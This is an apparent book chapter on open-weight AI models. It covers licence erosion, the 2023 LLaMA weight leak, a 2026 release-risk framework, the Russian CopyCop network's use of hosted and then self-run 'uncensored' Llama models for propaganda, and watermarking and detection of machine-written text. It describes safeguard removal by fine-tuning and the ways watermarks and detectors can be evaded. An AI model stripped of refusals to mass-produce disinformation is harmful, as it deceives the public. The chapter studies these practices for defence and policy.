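Licence restrictions often disappear when developers modify a model. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, compared 320,065 pairs of original and modified models and found that the licence differed in 15% of them. Most changes were from restrictive terms to looser ones. When developers replaced Google's Gemma licence, which requires them to pass on its terms, they most often chose Apache 2.0 or MIT, neither of which limits use. The 15% figure probably understates how often people drop restrictions, because many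 of the original models had none.

Programmers also sometimes drop a model's license restrictions when they build it into software. In *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025) found that 35.5% of moves from a model to an application replaced restrictive clauses with permissive terms.

Xu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *A governance horizon for ethical-use constraints in open-weight AI models*, followed the restrictions over several generations. They started with 1,916 models that carried ethical limits and traced 133,812 descendants. Public evidence of the limits halved every 1.31 steps, which implies roughly:

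share still showing limits after *h* steps = 2^(−*h*/1.31)

This gives 59% after one modification, 35% after two and 20% after three.

Xu and colleagues also asked how often an outsider could tell from public records whether limits applied to a model. This was possible for 38% of models after one step and 9% after seven, though the share rose above half at some steps in between. The main obstacle was missing information. Many developers had not stated a licence, which looks more like carelessness than defiance.

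Python software packages did better over long chains. Their terms also loosened at first but then roughly levelled off, which Xu and colleagues attribute to packages declaring their dependencies in an explicit, machine-readable form. Hugging Face could copy part of this by requiring every model to declare a licence. In a simulation where 75% of the models with unknown terms declared a licence, the depth at which outsiders could no longer judge most models rose from seven steps down the chain to about 20 on average, though individual runs varied widely.

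Better labels would mainly help people who want to follow the rules. A propagandist could republish BLOOM's full licence and still ignore its terms. There is no public evidence that the licence prevented any misuse, and anyone put off by it could have used GPT-J, which had been available without use limits for a year. BLOOM's size was probably a greater obstacle than its licence, since its weights take up about 350 gigabytes at two bytes each.

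### Whether a restricted model is open source

The free-software movement defined free software by four freedoms: to run a program for any purpose, study it, redistribute it, and distribute modified versions. A licence that forbids using a model for disinformation violates the first freedom, even if the ban is sensible. The Open Source Initiative kept these freedoms in its Open Source AI Definition of October 2024, which also requires developers to release the weights and code, and the training data where possible.

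BLOOM shows how confusing the word "open" can be. Solaiman put it in her most open category because BigScience had shared so much of the system and its development, but it isn't open source because its licence limits how it can be used. Mistral and Alibaba have released models under licences without use limits, yet many of these aren't open source either, because their makers keep the training data private. According to *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026), the same is true of OpenAI's gpt-oss, which has an Apache 2.0 licence.

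Withholding training data and restricting uses hinder different people. A scientist who wants to know where a model learned a false claim needs the training data, and a ban on harassment hardly affects her work. A hospital that wants to adapt BLOOM to explain test results can't do so because the licence forbids it, and having the training data would not help. Critics are right that developers should not call a restricted model open source, but the label is a poor guide to how useful a model is for research.

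### LLaMA's one-week gate

Meta announced LLaMA on 24 February 2023, in four sizes from 7 to 65 billion weights. In *Introducing LLaMA* (2023), Meta argued that restricted access to large models had kept researchers from understanding them and from reducing bias, toxicity and misinformation. Academics, industry laboratories, and people affiliated with government or civil society could apply for access through a form linked from the paper. Meta decided applications case by case and prohibited commercial use.

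LLaMA was attractive because it performed well for its size. *LLaMA* (2023) reports that the 13-billion-parameter version beat GPT-3 on most tests, although it was more than ten times smaller and could run on a single graphics processor. That made it practical for a university group or anyone else who obtained the file.

About a week later, someone posted the weights on the forum 4chan as a torrent, which lets users share files directly between their computers with no central server to shut down. Solaiman had warned weeks earlier that people approved to download a model could pass it on. In *Facebook's Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online*, Meta told Vice that some people had tried to get around the approval process, but that it still thought its approach balanced responsibility and openness.

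Meta then tried to have the copies removed. A Hugging Face notice by osanseviero, *Legal issue(s)*, told users that Meta had requested a takedown. After Meta's copyright complaint to GitHub (2023), GitHub applied the takedown to a network of 403 repositories. Copyright claims therefore worked on large websites, whether or not a court would have upheld them, but they could not remove the copies shared by torrent.

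### The senators' letter

On 6 June 2023 Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, the leaders of a Senate subcommittee on technology, wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, that the full model had leaked "regrettably, but predictably" (US Senate letter, 2023). They criticized Meta for apparently doing no meaningful risk assessment and asked how many researchers it had approved, how it had vetted them, and whether it had considered offering an API instead.

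The senators conceded that access to the full model allowed research and testing that closed systems made difficult. They offered little evidence of harm. People had used LLaMA to automate conversations on the dating app Tinder. LLaMA would also write a note from a supposed son asking for money, which ChatGPT refused to do. Beyond that, the senators found it "easy to imagine" spammers and criminals adopting the model.

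The son's note shows that LLaMA lacked a safeguard, but a fraudster could write that note in a minute without help. The model would be more useful to someone who wanted thousands of different notes, but the senators cited no such case. They also mentioned fraud and phishing carried out with ChatGPT, which hosting had not prevented. Some critics thought the letter itself did harm. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, called it a threat to open source and an example of the "politics of intimidation" (R Street Institute, *Senate letter to Meta on LLaMA leak is a threat*).

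### Harm and benefit from the leak

The lack of documented harm is only weakly reassuring, because nobody can monitor a model running on a private computer. Propagandists later ran a version of Llama 3 themselves, but Meta had offered those weights to the public, so we can learn little from that case about the 2023 leak.

The benefits are easier to see. *Runaway LLaMA* describes how users quickly adapted the model to cheaper hardware. One ran the largest version on a single data-centre processor, and the programmer Simon Willison ran the 13-billion-parameter version on a MacBook Pro. This helped people who could not afford a cluster of machines, including researchers. Stanford researchers built a chatbot, Alpaca, on LLaMA, but soon took down their public demonstration. The senators treated the episode as evidence of risk because Alpaca had given false and troubling answers, but the project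 also helped a university group learn how a model behaved.

However, not all of this research depended on the leak. Stanford was the kind of institution that could apply to Meta for access, so Alpaca is better evidence for sharing weights with researchers than for sharing them with everyone. The leak mainly extended access to hobbyists, independent researchers and companies. Their work on running models cheaply was valuable, but they could have done it after a public release, which came within five months.

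Meta's access restrictions delayed malicious users by about a week, compared with the four to seven months Shevlane estimated for GPT-2. A week was too short for anyone to prepare defences. The leak caused little known harm and brought real technical benefit, but this does not justify ignoring the risk, since Meta could not have known in February how people would use the model.

### Meta's later licences

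After the leak, Meta continued to release model weights rather than moving to hosted access. In July 2023 it released Llama 2 for commercial as well as research use, under a licence with a list of prohibited uses. VentureBeat had reported the plan in *Meta reportedly making LLaMA commercially available despite lawmaker inquiries*, soon after the senators' letter.

Llama 2's use policy resembles BLOOM's list, forbidding harassment and bullying among other things. Other terms protect Meta. A company with more than 700 million monthly users needed separate permission, which affected only a few of Meta's largest rivals. Anyone who sued claiming that Llama infringed their intellectual property also lost their licence. Gorwa and Veale point out that older software licences had similar terms for patents, which few people hold, while a huge number of people could reasonably make a copyright claim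 against a language model. A novelist who objected to Meta's use of her books would therefore have to choose between suing and using Llama.

Meta has since become more cautious about openness. Zuckerberg wrote in July 2025 that the company would have to be careful about what it chose to open source. AI Productivity reports that Meta sent a legal notice to a project called Heretic in 2026, so the company still seems to care about its licence terms. In the second version of its Advanced AI Scaling Framework, its policy on risks from its most capable models, Meta acknowledges that methods for monitoring open weights after release remain underdeveloped.

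### Deciding on release in 2026

Developers still have no shared rule for deciding when to publish weights; *Beyond the Binary* (2026) found none in February 2026. Later that year, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) published a detailed proposal, *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*. Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety, wrote it with Z.AI, the Chinese company that makes the GLM models. Z.AI has a commercial interest in open weights but also experience releasing them.

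Tse and colleagues want developers to consider where people will run the model, who might misuse it, what it can do, and how well society could absorb the harm. They consider a release unacceptable when the combined risk from the first three exceeds what society could absorb. They offer no formula for this comparison and leave it to the developer's judgment.

They are more definite about testing. A developer should measure what a well-resourced attacker could get out of the model by fine-tuning it, rather than how it behaves at release, because one skilled team can remove the safeguards and publish the result for everyone. The developer then estimates the model's marginal risk and places it in one of three zones.

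| Zone | Assessment | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Risk is broadly acceptable, even if users remove the safeguards | Publish the weights |
| Yellow | Risk is tolerable only with further measures | Release in stages, admit vetted users, or host the model while evaluating it |
| Red | The model crosses a red line, such as a serious cyber or biological threat | Suspend release |

Z.AI used a version of the yellow approach for GLM-5.3 in August 2026. Vetted security partners first tested the model in controlled settings. Z.AI then widened access and offered an API, and published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. This resembles OpenAI's release of GPT-2, except that Z.AI staged access to a single model. By keeping the weights in-house during testing, Z.AI also avoided Meta's mistake with LLaMA. Tse and colleagues still include controlled downloads for approved users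 among the options, but LLaMA gives little reason to trust such downloads with a dangerous model.

The framework covers propaganda. Its red lines, taken from a companion document of July 2026, include harmful manipulation and large-scale persuasion, a danger that OpenAI no longer tracks. Tse and colleagues also warn that users can strip watermarks from open-weight models, which makes disinformation and phishing harder to detect. But the framework has no separate category for fraud, so a developer could follow it without testing whether its model helps people run scams.

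Even for propaganda, the framework would probably restrict few models. Tse and colleagues recommend only light measures for models well below the best closed ones, and such models already write convincing posts and letters. That is a reasonable judgment about marginal risk, since withholding one more average model would achieve little. They consider removing hazardous material from the training data among the most durable defences, but it is also poorly suited to propaganda. A developer can leave out papers on dangerous viruses, but a model learns to write persuasive letters from ordinary ones.

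## CopyCop: a propaganda network that runs its own model

CopyCop is a network of fake news websites that promotes Russia's view of the war in Ukraine and attacks Western politicians. Its operators probably started with OpenAI's hosted models and later moved to open-weight models on their own server. The security company Recorded Future named the network. Other researchers treat CopyCop as the website arm of Storm-1516, a Russian influence operation that also spreads staged videos through influencers.

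Investigators believe that John Mark Dougan runs the sites. He is a former sheriff's deputy from Florida who fled to Moscow in 2016. In March 2024 he said that he owned several of the sites but denied that they were part of a Russian operation. In October 2025 he told NewsGuard (2025), a company that rates news sources, that he had never heard of the French sites.

In November 2026 hackers published data from Dougan's devices. *Dein Kampf ist an der Informationsfront* (Bernhard, 2026) reports that the data includes a simulation of a program he wrote to spread AI-written articles in bulk. *Hack Exposes Inner Workings of Russian Influence Operation "Storm-1516"* (Hock, 2026) reports that a Moscow think tank, the Center for Geopolitical Expertise, financed his work. The data is incomplete and came from an anonymous source. But Correctiv, the outlet behind both reports, checked samples of it,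 and one person confirmed sending Dougan an email that appears in it.

### From copying to rewriting

One of the earliest sites, DCWeekly, posed as an American news outlet. Until September 2023 it copied articles word for word, mostly from the Russian state broadcaster RT and the partisan American site The Gateway Pundit, and replaced the original outlet's name with its own. *Generative propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, 2025) found that from 20 September the articles had new wording, although their facts, quotations and pictures still matched articles published elsewhere on the same day. One article from 20 September stated that "OpenAI's GPT-3 language model" had generated it.

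More sites appeared in early 2024. Recorded Future's *Russia-Linked CopyCop Uses LLMs to Weaponize Influence Content at Scale* (2024) counted over 19,000 articles by March, excluding DCWeekly's. The sites seemed to publish automatically, once an hour. More than 90 articles on a British-themed site still contained the operators' instruction to take a conservative line against the French government.

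Recorded Future concluded from such traces that the operators had "very likely" used OpenAI's models. The New York Times, as quoted by Nieman Lab, also named ChatGPT. This evidence is good but indirect, since a model can be wrong about its own name and only OpenAI could check its records for the account.

If the attribution is right, the network used a hosted model to write for about six months, and neither the model's refusals nor OpenAI's monitoring prevented this. That is not very surprising, since a request to give a news article a conservative slant looks as innocent as the Chinese operators' requests for complaints about electricity bills.

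### A server in Moscow

In spring 2024 several of the sites had technical problems, including trouble reaching Western AI systems, according to a Washington Post investigation that the Sun Journal reprinted. Dougan asked the head of the Moscow think tank for money to build a server that could generate its own text. An officer of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service, provided funding, and the server was running by the summer. The Post based its account on more than 150 documents from a European intelligence service. Dougan said the documents must be forgeries.

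The U.S. Treasury's *Treasury Sanctions Entities in Iran and Russia That Attempted to Interfere* gives a similar account and adds that the GRU helped pay the rent on the apartment that housed the server.

Neither account identifies the models on the server. Recorded Future's *CopyCop Deepens Its Playbook with New Websites and Targets* (2025) tried to identify them from Dougan's public statements and from mistakes on the sites. At a Moscow roundtable in January 2025, he mentioned an "uncensored" version of Meta's Llama, meaning one altered to stop refusing requests. The following month, one of the sites published AI output that gave the model's knowledge cutoff as January 2023. The Llama model that Recorded Future considered the closest match has a cutoff of March 2023.

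| Claim | Main evidence | How certain |
|---|---|---|
| The network used OpenAI's models in 2023 and early 2024 | A note naming GPT-3, and instructions left in articles | "Very likely", according to Recorded Future |
| The GRU paid for a server in 2024 | Intelligence documents and the US sanctions notice | Well supported, though Dougan denies it |
| The network runs models itself | Dougan's statements, a script he showed on French television, and a login page linked to him | "Very likely", according to Recorded Future |
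| The models are altered versions of Llama 3 | Dougan's remark about Llama, and the January 2023 date | "Likely", according to Recorded Future |

The evidence is weaker for the more specific claims. Recorded Future also suggested two altered models, but chose them largely because they were the most popular of the right kind. It acknowledged that a model's answer about its own cutoff date can be inexact. Meta's licence terms did not stop the operators, whichever version they used.

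### Instructions left in French articles

In *Propaganda Forensics*, Icard, Vuichard and colleagues (2026) examined 2,646 French articles that 84 of the network's sites published between December 2024 and December 2025. They compared these with 2,385 articles on similar subjects by journalists at SIPA Ouest-France, a French newspaper group.

The researchers used an open-weight model to search the propaganda for instructions and comments that the operators had forgotten to delete. It found some on 50 of the 84 sites. In 115 articles, the generated text included comments on the writing itself, such as a note that the original story did not mention President Macron. Another 81, nearly all from one site, included text written in an assigned role, such as an expert with 30 years of experience. A further 42 contained stray English. Together these make up 9% of the articles, though the count is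 approximate because nobody compared the model's results with human readers' judgments.

The most revealing article contained a ten-point checklist on which the model had reported its progress. The operators wanted the story rewritten in French without changing its substance or mentioning other media. They also wanted it to criticize Macron and Ukraine's president and military leaders, and to praise Vladimir Putin. They told the model to focus on France's economic problems if the original mentioned them. The model wrote that the original did not, but added some economic criticism anyway.

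Other differences between the two collections fit this checklist. On average, 11% of the sentences in a propaganda article contained a quotation, compared with 32% in the newspaper articles. Nearly 10% of the propaganda articles shared more than half their sentences with another article, compared with 2.5% of the newspaper ones. These differences make it plausible that the operators used similar instructions widely, but they do not prove it, because propaganda might quote fewer people no matter who writes it.

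### Testing the model family

Icard and colleagues then tested Recorded Future's conclusion about Llama 3. Their method, called RAIDAR, relies on the finding that a language model asked to rewrite a text usually changes less of it if a machine wrote it, because such text already resembles what the model would produce. They scored each rewrite by how much of the original survived:

similarity = 1 − (single-character edits ÷ length of the longer text)

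For example, if an article and its rewrite are both 2,000 characters long and turning one into the other takes 600 edits, their similarity is 0.7. If Llama 3 had written the propaganda, a Llama 3 model should score higher when rewriting it than when rewriting the newspaper articles.

Seven open-weight models rewrote both collections, using seven different prompts. As predicted, all three Llama 3 models changed the propaganda less than the newspaper articles. But so did a Mistral model, which showed the largest difference, and another model built on Mistral's work. Alibaba's Qwen showed no significant difference, and Google's Gemma changed the propaganda more.

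These results support the theory that the network used Llama 3, but do not single it out. The operators may have used Mistral's models too, or the two families may leave similar traces. The test included no OpenAI model, so it cannot rule out that a hosted model wrote some of the articles. The collections also differ in style and purpose, which may affect how much a model changes them. A stronger test would include propaganda written by known models, to check whether the method identifies the right family.

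This research benefited from open weights. RAIDAR needs only a model's answers, so researchers could also apply it through an API. But without the weights, Icard and colleagues could not have tested the two altered Llama models that Recorded Future suspected the network of using. They also used Llama, Mistral and Qwen models to sort the articles by topic and find the leaked instructions. Had Meta withdrawn Llama 3, their study would have suffered more than the network, which could have kept its copies.

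### What the text generator added

DCWeekly is an unusual case of a propaganda site that can be compared before and after it adopted AI. Wack and colleagues obtained 22,889 of its articles from April to November 2023 and treated 20 September as the date of adoption.

The site published 2.4 times as many articles a day after the change as in its busier period beforehand. The comparison uses the busier period because output had dropped sharply in the two months before the change, and using those months would have exaggerated the increase.

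The range of topics widened too. Wack and colleagues used software to estimate how much of each article belonged to each of 28 topics, and calculated the entropy of these shares:

H = −Σ *pᵢ* log *pᵢ*

Here *pᵢ* is the share of the article about topic *i*. Entropy is zero when an article covers a single topic and rises as the article spreads more evenly over several. The average was 0.29 before the change and 0.45 after it. This measures the mixture within each article, so it is only an indirect sign of how varied the whole site was. But a separate analysis also found a shift in subject matter, with more international news and much more about guns and crime, even after accounting for the wars in Ukraine and Israel.

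To measure persuasiveness, the researchers surveyed 880 American adults. They randomly selected ten articles about the war in Ukraine from before the change and ten from after it. Participants read an article and rated how much they agreed with its main claim and how credible the website was. Both sets of articles raised agreement substantially above the baseline. The older articles were slightly more persuasive, but the difference was not statistically significant, and readers found the website equally credible with either set.

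The model therefore let the operators publish more without any clear loss of persuasiveness, though it did not make the articles more persuasive. That is still useful to a propagandist, because professional writers at RT and elsewhere wrote the older articles, while the newer ones had often started as ordinary news.

It is harder to say how much of the change was due to AI. At about the same time, DCWeekly switched sources from a few partisan sites to Fox News and a range of Russian state media. The wider choice of sources could explain much of the new variety. The model probably made the switch more attractive, since it could translate Russian articles and add a hostile tone to neutral ones. Wack and colleagues acknowledge that other things may have changed inside the operation, and they had no similar site without AI to compare it with.

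The operators also had the model rate how important each possible story was. For example, it gave 75 points to a Fox News article about alleged abuses at the American tax authority. The model seems to have taken over part of the job of choosing which articles to copy.

AI probably saved DCWeekly less labour than a comparison with Russia's best-known earlier operation suggests. In 2016 the Internet Research Agency employed 400 people and published almost 1,000 items a week at its height, according to *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations*. DCWeekly averaged about 650 articles a week over the eight months that Wack and colleagues studied, but it had already published thousands of articles before it used AI, by copying them. The agency's staff also posed as invented people and argued with strangers online, which is much more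 work than rewriting the news.

### Where the audience came from

Most of the AI-written articles seem to have had few readers. They made each site look like a working news outlet, so that an occasional invented story would seem more believable. Recorded Future's first report found that humans wrote the invented stories and that these drew most of the attention. One claimed that Ukraine's president had bought a former home of King Charles. One post sharing that story received over 250,000 views in a day.

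The operators registered 120 new websites over three days, starting the day after that report appeared. Recorded Future's *Russia-Linked CopyCop Expands to Cover US Elections, Target Political Leaders* (2024) found that the new AI-written articles received little or no amplification on social media. Similarly, of 35 American-themed sites that Recorded Future identified in April 2025, only six had carried an original fabrication or been mentioned on social media by September. The other 29 only republished rewritten news.

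France provides the best evidence that the network could reach a large audience without the websites. Five of Storm-1516's false stories there drew 55.8 million views between December 2024 and March 2025. When NewsGuard reported this in April, it had not yet seen a network of fake local news sites in the country. It later found 139 such sites, created between February and August 2025, so the stories had received little or no help from them.

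Videos and influencers explain much of this reach. During the 2024 American election campaign, a fake video accusing vice-presidential candidate Tim Walz of abusing a student received nearly 5 million views on X in less than a day. Researchers thought Dougan's network was probably behind it. Hock attributes the significant reach of some stories to a network of influencers. Recorded Future says CopyCop's stories regularly reach Categories 3 and 4 on the Breakout Scale and have reached Category 5. These ratings reflect the success of the stories that people promoted and are weak evidence about the thousands of other articles.

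The bulk articles may also reach people through chatbots that search the web, a strategy Dougan described at the Moscow roundtable. NewsGuard's *Russian Propaganda Campaign Targets France with AI-Fabricated Scandals, Drawing 55 Million Views* cites an earlier audit in which leading Western chatbots repeated Storm-1516's false claims 32% of the time. NewsGuard attributes this to the fake sites and to videos planted on YouTube. If NewsGuard is right, an article that no person reads could still mislead someone who asks a chatbot about its subject. An audit chooses its questions deliberately, so it doesn't measure how often people ask them.

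### Did a ban cause the move?

CopyCop appears to be a good example of displacement. After having trouble with Western AI services, the operators built their own server, then created over 300 websites in the first nine months of 2025, adding sites in Turkish, Ukrainian and Swahili. AI companies could no longer read their requests or close their accounts. If OpenAI had banned them, the company would have lost the ability to monitor them and achieved little else.

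But it is not clear that anyone banned them. The Post's article mentions difficulty with Western AI systems without naming a company or saying what the difficulty was. The problems it describes in detail concern web addresses. Somebody blocked one of the sites, and Dougan had to find a new address for DCWeekly. The Treasury likewise says the server was meant to avoid foreign web-hosting companies that would have blocked the operation, which is a different problem from losing a ChatGPT account.

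Dougan also had reasons to leave that did not depend on a ban. He complained at the roundtable that there were no very good models for amplifying Russian news, and said Russia should train models without Western bias. He had asked the Russian state news agency TASS for articles to use in fine-tuning. The Post's documents show he wanted to end his dependence on Western technology. Clint Watts of Microsoft told the paper that Dougan would also be less likely to be detected if he ran more of the operation himself. An expensive new server may also have appealed to Dougan because his backers were paying.

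A dated record of OpenAI closing the accounts would be the most direct evidence that a ban caused the move, especially if Dougan asked for a server soon afterwards and gave the closure as the reason. The articles could also provide a check. If a ban had stopped production, the number of rewritten news articles published each hour should have fallen afterwards and recovered once the server was running. It would also help to know whether similar networks that kept their accounts moved to open weights anyway. The hacked data may settle part of this, because it contains several years of Dougan's messages.

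The network's monthly views grew only modestly after the move. The Post reported that the network's reach rose from 37.7 million views in May 2024 to 64 million by October, and linked this to the new server. Both figures are running totals that start in September 2023, so they imply a little over 4 million views a month before May and about 5 million a month afterwards, when an American presidential election was approaching. The Walz video alone could account for a good part of the increase.

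The move may also have caused problems for the operators. One story about an alleged Russian attack plan included a note from the model saying that its rewrite aimed to be clear and concise. Recorded Future thinks that altering a model to stop refusals can make it worse at following instructions, and that the operators were struggling to get answers in the format their software needed. If so, losing access to better models made the propaganda easier to recognise, which would be a benefit of restricting them.

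However, the articles from the OpenAI period contained similar mistakes, so careless automation explains at least some of them. The known error rates can't be compared directly, because the 90 articles from 2024 were all on one site and contained the same instruction, while the 2026 study searched for any leftover text on 84 sites. A fair comparison would apply the same search to articles from both periods.

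Moving to a private server did not protect the rest of the operation. All 84 French sites in Icard and colleagues' study have since shut down. The European Union imposed sanctions on Dougan in 2025, and the leak later exposed his messages. But Storm-1516 was still active in 2026, when it tried to stir up voters before two German state elections.

### Why old models are good enough

As of December 2026, the best open-weight models are only slightly behind the best closed ones. Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) puts the gap at about three months for the leading Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, and about six months for the leading American one, Amazon's Ergo. These estimates use general benchmark scores, and the gap varies by task. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in October that open models were six to seven months behind in cybersecurity.

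The gap hardly matters for most of what CopyCop does. The Llama 3 models it probably used date from 2024 and have 8 billion weights, about a fiftieth as many as Llama 3.1 405B. But rewriting news is easy because the original article already supplies the facts, names and order of events. The model only has to translate or rephrase the text and change its tone, which doesn't require expert knowledge or keeping a long argument coherent. The DCWeekly survey results suggest that OpenAI's technology of 2023 could already do this without any clear loss of persuasiveness.

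Other kinds of propaganda would benefit more from a better model. The Iranian operators OpenAI caught in 2026 needed long English articles that real editors would accept, and a model that left notes in the text would have exposed them. But operators with that aim can now download much better models than Llama 3.

Restricting the newest models can therefore do little about bulk rewriting, since copies of older models still work as well as they did. CopyCop's operators would have everything they need to fill their websites even if a leading company never released its weights again. Restrictions may still delay misuse that needs abilities no open model has yet, though by Raschka's estimate the delay would often be only a few months.

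## SynthID-Text: marking and detecting machine-written text

Watermarking tries to make a model's text recognisable without restricting access to the model, so that a platform, an editor or an election authority can find out that a machine wrote it. The best-documented text watermark in everyday use is Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text. Anthropic announced in August 2026 that it would add a version of it to Claude's output. The idea is easier to follow in an earlier, simpler scheme.

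### Favouring half the vocabulary

A text generator writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability and picks one partly at random. Often several tokens would work equally well, and a watermark uses the choice among them to leave a pattern in the text.

*A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer et al., 2023) proposed a way to mark machine-written text. Before the model picks each token, the software combines the preceding text with a secret key and uses the result to split the vocabulary into a "green" list and a "red" list. It then adds a small bonus to the scores of the green tokens, so the model picks them more often. The split changes with the preceding text, so the same word may be green in one sentence and red in the next.

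Anyone with the key can repeat the splits and count the green tokens, without needing the model. *On the Reliability of Watermarks for Large Language Models* (2023), a follow-up study, gives the test:

z = (number of green tokens − γT) ÷ √(γ(1 − γ)T)

Here T is the length of the text in tokens and γ is the share of the vocabulary that is green. Suppose the text has 200 tokens and half the vocabulary is green. Unmarked text should contain about 100 green tokens. If the count is 130, then z = 30/√50 ≈ 4.2. If the tokens are independent, fewer than one in 50,000 unmarked texts would have a count that high.

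The same proportion is much weaker evidence in a short text. In a text of 20 tokens, 65% green is 13 tokens, and about one unmarked text in eight would have at least that many. This is too little evidence to justify accusing a student.

A larger bonus makes short texts easier to detect. In one set-up, Kirchenbauer and colleagues reached an average z above 5 with only 35 tokens. But a larger bonus also makes the model choose worse-fitting words more often.

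### A tournament between words

SynthID-Text avoids the bonus. The model's usual probabilities decide which words are in the running, and the key replaces the dice that would normally choose among them. Dathathri, See and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs*, call the method tournament sampling. It works like this:

1. The software combines the last few tokens with the secret key to produce a seed.
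2. From the seed, it assigns every token in the vocabulary a 0 or a 1 for each round of the tournament.
3. It draws a set of candidates using the model's usual probabilities. A likely token may appear several times.
4. It pairs the candidates. In each pair, the one with the higher number for round one goes through, and the software breaks ties at random.
5. The winners meet in round two, where the second set of numbers applies, and so on until one candidate is left. That candidate becomes the next token.

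Take a made-up example with eight candidates and three rounds. The model is continuing "The morning was cold and", and the seed produces these numbers:

| Word | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| grey | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| wet | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| windy | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| clear | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The pairs are grey and wet, grey and windy, wet and grey, and clear and grey. Wet, windy and wet win the first three. The fourth is a tie, and grey is picked at random. In round two, windy beats wet and grey beats wet. In the final, windy beats grey, so the model writes "windy". If the preceding words were different, the numbers would be too, and grey might win.

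Dathathri and colleagues typically used 30 rounds. A tournament that long would need over a billion candidates for every token, so the software calculates the outcome instead of drawing them all.

Someone with the key can check a text by computing the numbers for each token and averaging them. Unmarked text should average about 0.5. Marked text averages higher because marking tends to select tokens whose numbers are 1.

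How much more depends on how much choice the model had. For the first round, the expected number is

½ + ¼ × (1 − Σ *pᵢ*²)

where *pᵢ* is the model's probability for token *i*, and Σ *pᵢ*² is therefore the chance that both candidates in a pair are the same token. If they are the same, there is no contest and the winner has a 1 half the time. If they differ, at least one of them has a 1 three-quarters of the time. With two equally likely words, the expected number is 0.625. If one word has a probability of 99%, it is only about 0.505, which is almost impossible to tell from unmarked text without a very long passage.

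A tournament of pairs leaves each word as likely as it was before, averaged over all possible seeds. But the same few preceding words always produce the same seed, which could make a model repeat itself. The software therefore marks the next word only the first time those preceding words appear, and chooses it normally when they recur.

Google tested whether the watermark affected quality by adding it to some of its Gemini chatbot's responses. Across about 20 million watermarked and unwatermarked responses, users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings showed no statistically significant difference. Human raters who compared answers side by side saw no difference in quality either.

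This is strong evidence that ordinary users don't mind the watermark, although Google was testing its own product and thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings are a crude measure of writing quality. After Anthropic's announcement, critics still argued that influencing a model's choice of words must make its writing worse. Kalina Bontcheva, who co-chaired the drafting of the European Union's code on marking, replied that quality suffers only in very short texts, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (Uuk, 2026). The Gemini trial supports her, but it did not measure how often the watermark is still detectable after people have edited Gemini's text and published it elsewhere.

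### What a mark can tell a reader

According to Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026), even a clear detection shows only that Claude was probably involved. The test can't distinguish an article that Claude wrote from one that Claude heavily edited or translated. If Claude corrects only the grammar of a person's essay, there may be too few new words for the test to detect the watermark. The watermark contains no information about the user, so although it can help an editor reject an article, it can't help the police find the person who requested it.

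Failing to find a mark means even less, because the writer may have been a person or another company's model. Factual passages and computer code carry weaker marks because they allow fewer choices of wording. Rewriting also weakens a mark, though the follow-up study to Kirchenbauer's scheme found that the mark was still detectable after people had paraphrased the text, if the detector had about 800 tokens on average.

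The largest gap in watermarking is that it only covers text from models whose operators choose to use it. CopyCop's operators run their own model in Moscow and have no reason to add a watermark. If every hosted model added one, propagandists who feared detection would have another reason to use open-weight models. This could usefully deter them if open models were much worse, but open models are good enough for rewriting news.

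Many of the other cases involve text that is too short. The EU's code sets its threshold at 200 tokens, or roughly 150 words. Most social media comments are shorter than this, including the kind that the two Chinese operations wrote with ChatGPT in 2026. So are many fake reviews and scam messages. Software could pool a suspicious account's posts and test them together, but this would require enough posts from the same model and a way to tell which posts belonged together.

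Watermarks look more promising against operations like the Iranian one of 2025 and 2026, which placed long English articles with real editors. An editor who could check a submission for a watermark would learn that a chatbot had worked on it. But many honest freelance writers also use chatbots to polish their English, so the editor would still have to find out who the author was.

### Detectors that need no watermark

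Other detectors look for patterns common in model-written text, such as overused phrases or unusually predictable wording. They don't need the model maker's cooperation, so they can in principle detect text from open-weight models. The rewriting test that researchers tried on CopyCop's articles is a detector of this kind.

OpenAI's detector for GPT-2 identified most of that model's output, but its successor, a general classifier released in January 2023, did far worse on newer models. In OpenAI's own evaluation, the classifier identified only 26% of machine-written text and wrongly flagged 9% of human writing. OpenAI withdrew it that July because of its low accuracy.

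Detection errors affect some writers more than others. In *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (2023), Liang and colleagues tested seven detectors on human-written essays from an English-language exam. On average, the detectors flagged 61% of the essays as machine-written, probably because people with a limited vocabulary write more predictably and the detectors treated predictable text as a sign of AI.

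The best commercial detectors have improved a great deal since then. *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) compared three commercial detectors and an open-source one on texts of several genres and lengths. Pangram, one of the commercial detectors, almost never mistook human writing for machine writing or the reverse, even on passages of under 50 words. It was the only detector that could keep false accusations to 0.5% or less without missing much more of the machine-written text. The open-source detector performed much worse.

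A false-positive rate of 0.5% is very good, but it can still harm many people when an institution checks everything. Suppose a university receives 10,000 essays, 500 of them machine-written, and its detector catches 98% of those. It would correctly flag 490 essays, but also about 48 of the 9,500 written by people, so roughly one accused student in eleven would be innocent. If only 100 of the essays were machine-written, about a third of the accused would be innocent. A university could reasonably treat a flag as a reason to talk to a student, but not as proof that a machine wrote the essay.

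People can also learn to detect machine-written text. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) asked five people who often used chatbots for writing to judge 300 articles, and their majority vote was wrong only once. The group was small, and its members had plenty of time for each article, unlike a moderator with thousands of posts to check.

These results were for models from 2024 and 2025, and a detector trained on one generation of models may miss text from the next. The European Union's code, published in June 2026, treats detection without marks as optional. Its drafters thought such tools were not yet mature enough to meet the law's requirements by themselves. Even if the best detector works well on English essays, that position seems sensible, because a legal duty must hold for every model and language.

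### Marks and open weights

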